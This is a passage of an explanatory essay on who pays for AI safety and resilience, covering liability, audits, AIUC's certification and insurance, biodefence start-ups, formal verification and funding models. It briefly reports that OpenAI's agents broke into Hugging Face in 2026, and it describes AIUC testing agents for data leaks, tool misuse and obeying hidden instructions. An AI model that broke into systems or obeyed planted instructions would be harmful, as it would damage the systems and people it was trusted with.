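Customers decide what a safety product is worth by looking at their own losses. If an AI accident would mostly hurt other people, their losses are an externality, meaning a loss to people outside a transaction that its price doesn't reflect. An agent that deletes its owner's files creates almost no externality, but one that helps someone shut down a power grid could create an enormous one.

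### An accident with a 1 percent chance

Suppose a company's AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a serious accident, which would cost the company $50 million and everyone else $5 billion. A start-up offers a product that halves the chance.

On average the product saves the company half a percent of $50 million, or $250,000 a year. It saves society as a whole, including the company, half a percent of $5.05 billion, or about $25 million. If the start-up charges $1 million a year, the company will refuse, even though the protection is worth about 25 times that price to society. The start-up might make the sale at $200,000, but it would earn less than a hundredth of what its product is worth to society, which leaves little to spend on improving it.

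Courts can narrow the gap by making the company pay for other people's losses. If it had to pay for all of them, the product would be worth the full $25 million to it. But no company can pay more than it owns, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment-proof problem" in a 1986 article. If the company has $500 million in assets, the product is worth at most $2.5 million a year to it, a tenth of its value to the public. A company with $20 million in assets would value the product at no more than $100,000, although its AI system might be just as dangerous. Shavell also showed that such companies have less reason to buy liability insurance, because they would be paying to cover debts they could never settle.

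Liability does nothing about the very worst outcomes because, as Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, nobody will be left to sue if AI wipes out humanity.

### How much a careful buyer spends

Even a buyer that bears all the harm should usually spend much less than its expected loss. In a 2002 study of computer security, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb assumed that each extra dollar of protection lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. A firm should therefore stop once another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. For the two families of loss functions they examined, a firm always reaches this point by the time it has spent about 37 percent (1/*e*) of its expected loss.

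The company in the example expects to lose 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000 a year, so its ceiling would be about $184,000. This is only a rough guide, because Gordon and Loeb assume the firm can buy protection a little at a time, and an all-or-nothing product can be worth somewhat more. Other researchers have found loss functions for which the best amount to spend is above 37 percent of the expected loss.

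Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues later added externalities to the model. For the same kinds of function, the best amount for society to spend is also at most 37 percent of the expected loss, counting everyone's losses. In the example, that limit is about $18.6 million a year, roughly a hundred times the company's. A forecaster who adds up all the damage AI might do will therefore greatly overestimate the market for preventing it.

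### Who pays when one company builds the model and another uses it

The provider of a language model and the businesses that use it can both pay to make it safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much each would spend if it cared only about profit. In Tsoy's analysis, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's does not.

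The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm separately bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do for its own chatbot.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone can predict the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last one. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

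*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*, where *N* = *k* + (*n* + 1)^*ρ*

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents before any additional safety training. *N* is the effective amount of safety data, which combines the firm's own examples (*k*) with the provider's (*n*). The exponent *β* sets how quickly data reduces the extra cost. If it is 0.5, four times as much data halves that cost. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how well the provider's general data suits the firm's task. If it is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples do about as much good as 100 of the firm's.

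The provider and each firm split the profit the firm gains by using the model, so the provider collects only part of the benefit of its safety work. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $600,000 and save ten agencies $100,000 each on their own training, or $1 million in total. If the provider can capture half of that through higher fees, it gets $500,000, which doesn't cover the cost, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would have been willing to pay the $600,000 between them, but each bargains alone, after the provider has made its decision. Tsoy concludes that the provider may invest too little.

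The agencies, by contrast, tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. If enough agencies sell similar products, they invest too much even when the benefit to consumers of buying those products is counted. Three agencies are enough when the products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), but it takes eight at 0.5.

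Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out any harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for, so the result does not mean that customers are safer than they should be. When an appendix includes this harm, the best level of spending rises if training can prevent most of it.

Minimum standards work fairly well in the model. A minimum for the firms changes nothing if they already exceed it, and a stricter one raises safety. If a regulator instead sets a minimum for the provider, the firms may do less training themselves, but the combined level of safety does not fall. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which had a single firm, weak regulation could lower safety. Tsoy's results assume perfect enforcement, though. A very strict standard could also make firms give up the provider's model or drive the provider out of the market.

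Tsoy also finds that safety doesn't change if a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, because the provider raises its fees.

The most important limit of this work is that it excludes catastrophic risk. Tsoy models smaller errors that cost the firms money and become steadily rarer with more training. The model helps explain why businesses buy chatbot filters, but it is no reason to expect them to buy enough protection against severe risks, whose victims may have no dealings with either the firms or the provider.

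### Liability, audits and reporting

AI companies already face large legal claims. In 1996, US internet companies received broad protection from lawsuits over what their users posted. *AI: No Section 230 for AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that AI companies have no equivalent. Insurers who specialise in AI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

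But much of this has little to do with what safety companies sell. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, for example, was over copyright, and a monitor for rogue agents would not have prevented that claim. Liability also works best when the victim can prove who caused the harm, which could be difficult after an attack that used several companies' models.

Required audits create demand more directly. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Few companies are large enough to be covered. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year for their audits, they would spend $50 million in total, about half of Alice's current annual revenue. The audits could lead developers to spend even more on other safety products,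 since a developer whose auditor finds its monitoring inadequate has a reason to buy better monitoring. That depends on auditors being willing to report problems at the companies that pay them.

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer with three days to report an incident may well want software that records what its agents did. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest developer covered. Developers that don't look for incidents also have fewer to report, so these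 laws would work better alongside audits.

Mandatory reporting could also help by starting to build the long record of AI accidents that insurers and customers lack.

### Government purchasing

A government can also require safety measures from companies that want to sell to it. Britain planned to do this with AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool that it would first offer to businesses and later build into its procurement rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*. The tool is free and sets only a baseline of good practice. A supplier could complete it without hiring anyone, so the tool would bring safety companies little revenue unless the government also asked for outside evidence.

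The government expects the British market for AI assurance to grow from about £1 billion to £6.5 billion by 2035 with the right support. That is roughly 18 percent a year for over a decade, longer than most venture funds last. Requiring independent testing for government contracts would probably increase sales more than the rest of the government's plan, which includes grants, a shared terminology and possibly quality marks for products.

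### The AI Underwriting Company

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) tries to create demand without waiting for a law. Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, founded it with Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang. It launched publicly in July 2025 with a $15 million seed round led by the investor Nat Friedman, with participation from Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). By September 2026 the company had raised $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

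Kvist argues from the history of insurance. Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurer in response to house fires, the insurance industry gave rise to a laboratory that tests electrical appliances, and car insurers developed crash-test standards. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," Kvist told Fortune (2025). AIUC wants to do something similar for AI agents with a standard, an audit and insurance. The cost and availability of cover depend on the audit's results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). A company that sells agents could therefore save on insurance by buying a good monitor.

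The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. A company seeking certification first works with AIUC to fix gaps in its controls. AIUC then attacks the company's AI agent to see whether it makes things up, leaks data, misuses its tools or obeys hidden instructions. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence. Schellman, the first such auditor, says it does not advise the companies it audits. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that companies that already have good AI governance may finish in five to ten weeks. After certification, AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter and the auditor returns each year.

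The voice-AI company ElevenLabs bought the first policy in February 2026. It covers data leaks as well as financial losses caused by an agent's hallucinations, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million.

AIUC does not seem to pay the claims itself. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cites reports that AIUC designs, prices and sells the insurance for a commission, while a licensed insurer issues the policy and pays for losses. Critics object that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The founders reply that careless certification would cost AIUC money directly. That argument is weaker if the reports are right, because most of the loss would fall on the insurer first. AIUC would still suffer if its insurers lost confidence in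 it.

A certificate may also cover less than a customer assumes. The standard does not define an "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify and with which tools, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. For example, a certificate for a company's customer-service agent does not cover another agent the company uses to move money.

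The standard is weakest on severe risk. Its "society" controls require companies to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that companies can meet requirements in this area and in the safety area with documents alone. An insurer has little reason to be stricter, because a catastrophe would cause far more harm than the policy covers.

### Exclusions and the limits of cover

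AIUC's best sales argument may be that other insurers are withdrawing. Most existing policies contain no wording about AI, and the broker Aon estimates that such policies account for more than 90 percent of the AI risks that insurance now covers. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard US policy forms introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. Insurers that adopt it do not have to pay under a general liability policy for injuries, property damage or advertising claims that arise from generative AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

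CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* predicts more exclusions when companies renew their policies, and warns that these may make businesses give up on AI. Businesses could instead buy special cover and adopt the safeguards it requires, or keep using AI uninsured. At least one more insurer now offers special cover. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

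*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that rather than exclude AI from their policies, insurers should require customers to manage their risks in return for cover. It also notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complicated investments without demanding enough transparency, which made those investments more attractive and helped them spread around the world. A weak AI certificate backed by insurance could similarly persuade businesses to trust agents they shouldn't.

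Small policies limit what even good insurance can do. In the earlier example, a $50 million policy would cover 1 percent of outsiders' losses. The insurer would expect to pay $500,000 a year in claims, so a product that halved the risk would save it $250,000. If the insurer passed all of that on as a discount for buying the product, the company would gain no more than the product was worth to it without insurance. Insurance can make a company notice a risk it had ignored, but policies this small leave nearly all of the externality in place.

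Higher insurance limits would help, and the biggest AI companies apparently want them. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says these companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Testudo offers about $9 million per customer and the reinsurer Munich Re up to $50 million, according to Parekh. One reason limits are low is that insurers price risks from past claims, and AI has a short history, as IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* explains. Another is that thousands of customers may use the same model, so a single fault could lead all of them to claim at once.

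GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers other arrangements for catastrophes. Developers could pool their money in a mutual insurer, or sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Governments could write special liability rules or agree to cover losses above a certain level. US nuclear operators already combine private insurance with cost-sharing for larger accidents and a legal cap on what they owe. A government guarantee would help pay victims, but it could reduce developers' incentive to prevent accidents unless they paid for the guarantee according to their risk.

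### Did the incidents of 2026 change what companies buy?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. During the alarm that followed, Dotan, Weber and colleagues spoke to start-up founders and found them mainly concerned about cybersecurity (*For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, 2026). Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the AI assistant company Town, said continuous security monitoring had previously cost too much to be worthwhile but now made sense.

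Companies were moving money from older security software to AI tools, but the change seems to have started before the break-in. *The Information* traced it to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model that spring, which set off a rush for tools to fight attackers. So companies probably moved more money because they feared what other people could do with AI than because they learned that an agent could go wrong by itself.

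Safety companies may not receive this money. OpenAI and Anthropic are selling cyber defence too, and the infrastructure company Modal has used AI models to replace some of the work of expensive security consultants. Demand could also fade. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the faults these tools find are in old systems, which would need less attention once companies fixed them.

OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire after its own breaches is better evidence that incidents change spending. But OpenAI is only one potential buyer, and it was reacting to harm it had already suffered.

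### When a law arrives late

The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before the deadline postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

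A start-up that spends $200,000 a month building compliance software would need another $3.2 million to get through a 16-month delay if customers postponed their purchases until the new deadline. It would have to ask investors for that money without the revenue growth that a Series A now requires. Some large customers will buy early because they need more than a year to prepare, but others may wait to see whether the deadline moves again. The start-up could cut staff, find another product or sell itself. An accounting firm that offers AI audits can rely on its other services while it waits, so established companies may end up with much of the new market.

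A safer plan is to sell something that customers want now and that a later law would make more of them buy. AIUC comes close, because its certificate is useful whenever a business asks an AI supplier for evidence of safety. But its prospects depend on how many businesses ask, and *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reported that start-up founders had mixed reactions to the certificate at its launch.

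The plan is hardest to follow for companies that work on severe risk, because fewer customers want their products unless a law requires them. A start-up that prepares for the Illinois audits has to survive until 2028 before the law brings it any revenue. Only a handful of developers would have to be audited, and a single amendment could postpone nearly all of their orders.

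## Who pays for protection that benefits everyone

A filter on a bank's chatbot mainly protects the bank that bought it, while a network that detects a new virus early protects nearly everyone. Economists call the network's protection a public good because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and the supplier cannot easily exclude people who haven't paid.

Public goods are hard to sell because people can benefit from them without paying. Suppose a warning network would cost $50 million a year and save each of 100 large employers $2 million a year in avoided shutdowns. The savings total $200 million, four times the cost, so every employer would come out ahead if they split the cost equally, at $500,000 each. But an employer that doesn't pay still gets the warnings if the others fund the network. Economists call this free-riding, and if enough employers try it, nobody builds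 the network.

A court might hold the company in the earlier accident example liable for harm its AI caused. But no court can make anyone pay for a natural pandemic, and a terrorist who engineered one could not pay for the damage. The network could sell its warnings only to subscribers, but an outbreak would spread further if few people knew about it, so this would destroy much of the network's value.

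Most resilience companies sell something between a private product and a public good. A dose of medicine, for example, helps one patient, and its maker can refuse to supply it without payment. But everyone benefits from readiness, which means having a tested drug and a factory able to make it before an outbreak starts. Patients and hospitals will pay for doses once people are ill, but somebody else has to pay for readiness in the years before.

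### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He argued that people should speed up the development of technologies that favour defenders over attackers. His examples include air filtration, vaccines, more secure software and tools that help people check what is true. The *d* stands for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic", because Buterin fears that a central authority strong enough to protect everyone could itself become a threat.

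Defensive acceleration (def/acc) appeals to people who want neither to race ahead with every technology nor to slow them all down. Entrepreneurs First built its def/acc programme around the idea. OpenAI uses the same language in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which describes how vetted developers and US government partners can get access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

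Defensive acceleration helps founders choose what to build, but it does not give them paying customers. Buterin's 2025 follow-up essay discusses how to fund projects that help very large numbers of people but have no natural business model.

Defence may also speed up more slowly than attack. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that AI's help in the laboratory could improve as fast as computing does, while the physical infrastructure of defence will not. An attacker may need only one working design, but defenders also need clinical trials, factories and protective equipment, which are expensive however good the software is.

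### Red Queen Bio and Valthos

Red Queen Bio designs antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. Its AI proposes antibodies that should bind tightly to a viral target. The company then produces these antibodies in cells it grows, tests them, and uses the results to improve the next designs. Tighter binding means smaller doses, so a factory can protect more people.

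*OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's first targets are influenza viruses, including bird flu, and that it intends to begin clinical trials in 2027. It wants to target coronaviruses, relatives of smallpox and viruses similar to Ebola later. OpenAI led its $15 million seed round in November 2025, joined by Halcyon and Fifty Years. By September 2026, the company had raised $36 million in total.

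Flu is a sensible place to start because people catch it every year. In November 2025 the drug company Merck agreed to pay about $9.2 billion for Cidara, whose main product is a long-acting drug to prevent seasonal flu. An antibody that worked on both seasonal and pandemic flu could therefore pay for itself in years without a pandemic. It is much harder to see who would buy protection against an engineered relative of smallpox that nobody has caught. Red Queen Bio says it has not yet worked out the business model for AI biosecurity and is borrowing ideas from catastrophe insurance.

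Valthos, a New York company, sells AI software designed to identify dangerous biological sequences quickly and update medicines in response, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. It plans to leave manufacturing and distribution to pharmaceutical partners, according to *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding* (2025). That spares it the cost of factories, but its work reaches patients only if a drug company also expects to be paid.

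The US government will be one of Valthos's main customers, according to *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks*. Chief executive Kathleen McMahon previously ran the life sciences division of Palantir, a data company that grew by selling to security agencies, and plans to work with officials and commercial customers in a similar way. But Palantir built its government business while US spending on homeland security was rising sharply after the attacks of September 2001, and biodefence spending has not risen like that lately. In its 2026 budget, the White House proposed cutting funding for BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies, by about 36 percent. Congress refused, but the dispute gives a start-up that relies on government sales reason to worry.

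An attack would probably lead the government to spend more on biodefence. US biodefence spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to $4 billion in 2002, after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. But much of the new money went on anthrax, and a congressional investigation found that one company's anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for a decade. A start-up that survives until the next attack may find that the government is buying protection mainly against the pathogen used in that attack.

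Governments can also do the work themselves. Britain is setting up a nonprofit AI Biosecurity Lab to detect threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, which overlaps with what both companies do. It has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing, model credits and support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will work with private companies and could become a customer for some of them. So far, the only start-up it has named as a partner is Basecamp Research, which is providing models and expertise.

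### When the developer of the risk funds the defence

OpenAI's models may make it easier to design a dangerous virus, and OpenAI has invested in a company that designs treatments for such viruses. Critics say OpenAI is funding protection against a risk it helps to create.

I think people who create a risk should pay to reduce it, and taxpayers would otherwise have to. Red Queen Bio makes a version of this argument, which it calls "defensive co-scaling". It argues that spending on defence has to grow with spending on AI because government budgets will not grow fast enough on their own.

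The better objections are about the amount and the terms. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion when it led the seed round, and the whole $15 million round was 0.003 percent of that. OpenAI also bought shares, so it could profit if fear of AI-designed viruses grows. And it decides how much to contribute. Seetharaman (2025), in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, reports that OpenAI would consider investing in more such start-ups, but it has no obligation to do so. A levy on all frontier developers would fit the principle better. If their combined revenue were $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million annually, and no developer could leave the others to pay.

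Some critics feared more specifically that OpenAI's models would gain access to automated equipment for making viruses, and complained that the founders did not answer questions about this at the launch. Red Queen Bio now says it never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens and never does dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. Those are the right commitments, but outsiders would have more reason to trust them if an independent inspector could check compliance. The company works with frontier developers to map biological threats from their models, so it also needs to be free to report findings those developers may not welcome. It is a public benefit corporation and says its governance puts its mission ahead of any one partnership.

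OpenAI made a much larger commitment to cyber defence in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when it committed $1 billion to help protect essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). But much of this is help in kind. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* lists subsidised access to its own security models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. A discount valued at list price costs OpenAI less than the same amount in cash, and it introduces thousands of organisations to OpenAI's products. A hospital that could never have afforded such tools is better off, but a security start-up that had hoped to sell to that hospital may have lost a customer.

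### Proving that shared software is correct

Much of the world's software relies on code that anyone can use for free and few people fund. OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for a large share of websites, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. The flaw let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Every company using OpenSSL would have benefited from an earlier fix, but nearly all of them had left that work to others.

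Formal verification could find such flaws before attackers do. A formal proof shows that a program obeys a stated rule in every case, not just the cases somebody thought to test. Specialists used to need months or years to write a proof, so the method was mostly confined to fields such as aircraft controls, but AI has made proofs much cheaper.

With Alan, a product of the London start-up Sequent, an engineer states a rule in ordinary language, such as that no user may withdraw more than their balance. AI then searches for a proof that the code follows the rule. A separate program, which uses no AI, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Sequent raised $2.2 million in a round that Tallinn's firm Metaplanet co-led (Dina, 2026, *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*).

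Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads Vyper, a free programming language for Ethereum. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler, the program that turns Vyper code into instructions a computer can run. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to steal more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Curve and other projects. Proving the compiler correct would be a public good, because it would protect everyone who uses Vyper, whether or not they pay. Sequent's first paying customer, Curve, instead paid for a private good, a narrower proof that no user can take more than a set amount from depositors in one type of its pools. Curve has an obvious reason to buy this proof, since attackers have already used a software flaw to steal from it.

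&Truth, a public benefit corporation, announced $70 million of seed funding in October 2026, about 32 times what Sequent raised, and plans to give away more of its work. Its founders include the computer scientists Clark Barrett of Stanford and Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore. It is building a shared library of mathematical models of software, which it intends to release as open source, and a "specification factory" that turns business requirements into precise rules for a proof to check. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* notes that the company has announced no product or customer and has described its investors only as leaders in AI safety and venture capital.

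&Truth says AI makes proofs at least 100 times faster to produce and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. Together, these speedups would cut two years of continuous work to less than two hours. The scarce skill would then be deciding what to prove, because a proof shows only that a program follows the rules someone wrote. A program could provably stop customers from overdrawing their accounts and still send every customer's address to a stranger if nobody wrote a rule against it.

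&Truth could therefore earn money from an open library by giving away the models and charging banks or power companies for writing rules and checking their private code. Other software companies have done well by giving away a core product and selling related services. But customers would pay first for their own systems, and investors would expect most of the staff to work on those. Someone would still have to pay for proofs of widely used open-source software like OpenSSL.

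### Proving where a chip is

Lucid Computing's proofs of where an AI model is running depend on knowing where the chips are. Governments care where the chips are because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers move some anyway. Such proofs could also help enforce an agreed slowdown, and every country would benefit if the proofs worked.

The usual proposal for locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 30 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be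 busy. A thief who extracted the key could also fake a fast reply.

The owner of a chip usually knows where it is and has little reason to pay for proof. Some private customers would pay, such as a hospital that must keep patient records in its own country and wants evidence that its cloud provider complies. A legal requirement would create a much bigger market. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips that US companies export.

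But policy in this area changes quickly. The Biden administration published worldwide limits on chip exports in January 2025, and the Trump administration scrapped them that May. A law might also benefit chipmakers more than Lucid. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, has already built an optional service that can show customers where theirs are. Lucid's best argument for independence is that a government may not want to rely on a seller to report its own missing chips, especially one from a rival country.

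### Turning public benefit into revenue

Governments most often pay for resilience through development contracts. In September 2026, for example, BARDA awarded SCYNEXIS up to $214 million for an antifungal drug, according to The Biotech Times' *SCYNEXIS wins $214m BARDA contract to develop SCY-247 antifungal* (2026). The government takes no shares, so existing investors keep their full stake. But the company may not receive the full amount, because agencies usually release such money in stages and can stop. The contract also runs only until the company applies for approval, with no guarantee that anyone will buy the drug afterwards.

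In an advance market commitment, buyers promise to pay a set price for a product that is not yet available, provided it meets their requirements. If no company succeeds, they pay nothing. The best-known example began in 2009, when Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Rich countries already had such a vaccine, but manufacturers had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries.

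A manufacturer that joined had to offer doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. On its early doses it also received a subsidy of $3.50, which brought the price to $7. Its share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the target, 200 million doses a year, it agreed to supply. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year:

- Share of the target: 30 million ÷ 200 million = 15 percent
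- Subsidy: 15 percent of $1.5 billion = $225 million
- Doses that earned the subsidy: $225 million ÷ $3.50 = about 64 million, out of 300 million over ten years
- Maximum revenue: 300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1.275 billion

The subsidy helped pay for the factory early on, and the price cap kept the vaccine affordable later. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder wrote in 2020 that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those children would have got the vaccine without the programme. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the subsidy was too generous to two very profitable companies.

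The method works best when buyers can describe what they want in advance. They could list the pneumococcus strains a vaccine had to cover, but they cannot do that for a virus nobody has designed yet. They could instead promise to pay for a proven ability, such as producing a working antibody against any new flu strain within 100 days. The method may suit verified software better than medicine. Governments and cloud companies could pledge, say, $20 million for a version of a widely used software library with proofs that it follows 50 agreed rules, and a computer could check those proofs in an afternoon. As far as I know, nobody has made such a pledge.

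Selling to both defence and civilian buyers makes a company less dependent on either. An army and a hospital may want the same test for an unfamiliar infection. US agencies sometimes combine their money. Under the U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with the National Institutes of Health, the health agency transfers funds to a defence office, which awards contracts for treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment against pandemics and weapons. This could spare a start-up from seeking two contracts. Joint funding does not help much if both agencies cut their budgets in the same year. A product that meets an army's requirements may also be too expensive for a hospital.

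Philanthropists can also be customers. If a foundation buys a million respirators for a stockpile at a price of $20 million, the manufacturer earns revenue for a product, whereas a research grant of the same size pays for work whether or not it produces any respirators. Purchases like these could give founders working on severe risks a reason to start companies. But if one or two foundations account for most of a company's sales, the company depends on them much as a nonprofit depends on one or two donors.

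### An approved drug and a bankrupt company

Achaogen did almost everything its public funders wanted. The California company developed plazomicin, an antibiotic for infections that resist other drugs, with more than $100 million in BARDA support. US regulators approved it for complicated urinary tract infections in June 2018, but sales that year were less than $1 million. Achaogen went bankrupt in April 2019, and the World Health Organization added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines later that year.

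Doctors had good reasons for using so little plazomicin. Bacteria evolve resistance to any antibiotic in wide use, so hospitals keep new ones for patients whom older drugs cannot help. Treatment lasts only days, and the older drugs are cheap. Regulators had also declined to approve plazomicin for bloodstream infections, so Achaogen lost some of its most valuable sales. The company still had to pay for a sales force, manufacturing and further studies. Achaogen earned money only when patients took the drug, even though the public also benefited from having it in reserve.

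BARDA's support got Achaogen to approval, but the company then had too few buyers. The same thing could happen to Red Queen Bio if it develops a defense against a smallpox-like virus that never appears. A large development contract is therefore weak evidence that a resilience company has a viable business.

Since 2022, England's health service has paid a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, however many doses it uses. The makers earn money for keeping the drugs available and have no reason to push doctors to prescribe more. A government could pay for pandemic antibodies in the same way, even in years without a pandemic. But England is too small a market to support a new drug by itself. Other countries would have to pay their share, and each could be tempted to wait for the others to pay.

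### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become one of the largest funders of resilience. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) reported that the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and that it was making an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The Foundation did not say how it would divide the money or when it would finish spending it. OpenAI later said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year across curing diseases, AI resilience, jobs and community programmes.

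The firm figures for resilience alone are much smaller. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising grants worth more than $130 million, about half of 1 percent of the $25 billion. The Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas: biological resilience, cyber resilience, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In biology, the Foundation favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In cyber defence, it plans to concentrate on organisations that cannot afford to protect themselves. These are sensible choices for a philanthropist because ordinary customers are least likely to pay for them.

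The Foundation has not said whether companies can receive the resilience money. US law allows a charity to pay or invest in a company if doing so serves its charitable purpose, and the Foundation seems to have done this before. *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in the funding directory Kindora, lists a public benefit corporation, Turnio PBC, among the Foundation's recent recipients. But a sister programme has so far funded only nonprofits and universities. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that no single institution has enough incentive to fund. This public-goods argument applies equally well to open-source proofs or an early-warning network.

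Companies have a clearer route to help from OpenAI itself. Small and medium-sized companies can apply for in-kind support through its biodefence programme, according to Kindora, if their projects have a clear public benefit and they intend to share or license the results widely. Model access could lower an antibody company's design costs, but it would not fund a clinical trial. The sharing condition may also put off investors who want exclusive rights to a drug.

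The Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's. If AI grows quickly, its stake in OpenAI should gain value and the Foundation can spend more on defence, which is roughly what Red Queen Bio means by co-scaling. But a disaster involving OpenAI's models could cut the value of the stake when the world most needed the money. A resilience company would be safer relying on cash the Foundation sets aside now, or on binding contracts to buy finished products, than on a promise that depends on OpenAI's future share price.

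## Whether the returns are large enough for venture capital

A safety company can have paying customers, reduce a real risk and still disappoint a venture fund, which depends on a few very large successes. Larger firms have now bought enough AI security companies, at prices that are at least roughly known, to compare what a fund needs with what buyers pay.

### What a $50 million fund needs

Suppose a fund raises $50 million and wants to return $150 million to its limited partners. The managers keep a fifth of the profit, so the fund needs a profit of $125 million to give the limited partners their $100 million gain:

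- Money needed from exits: $50 million + ($100 million ÷ 0.8) = $175 million
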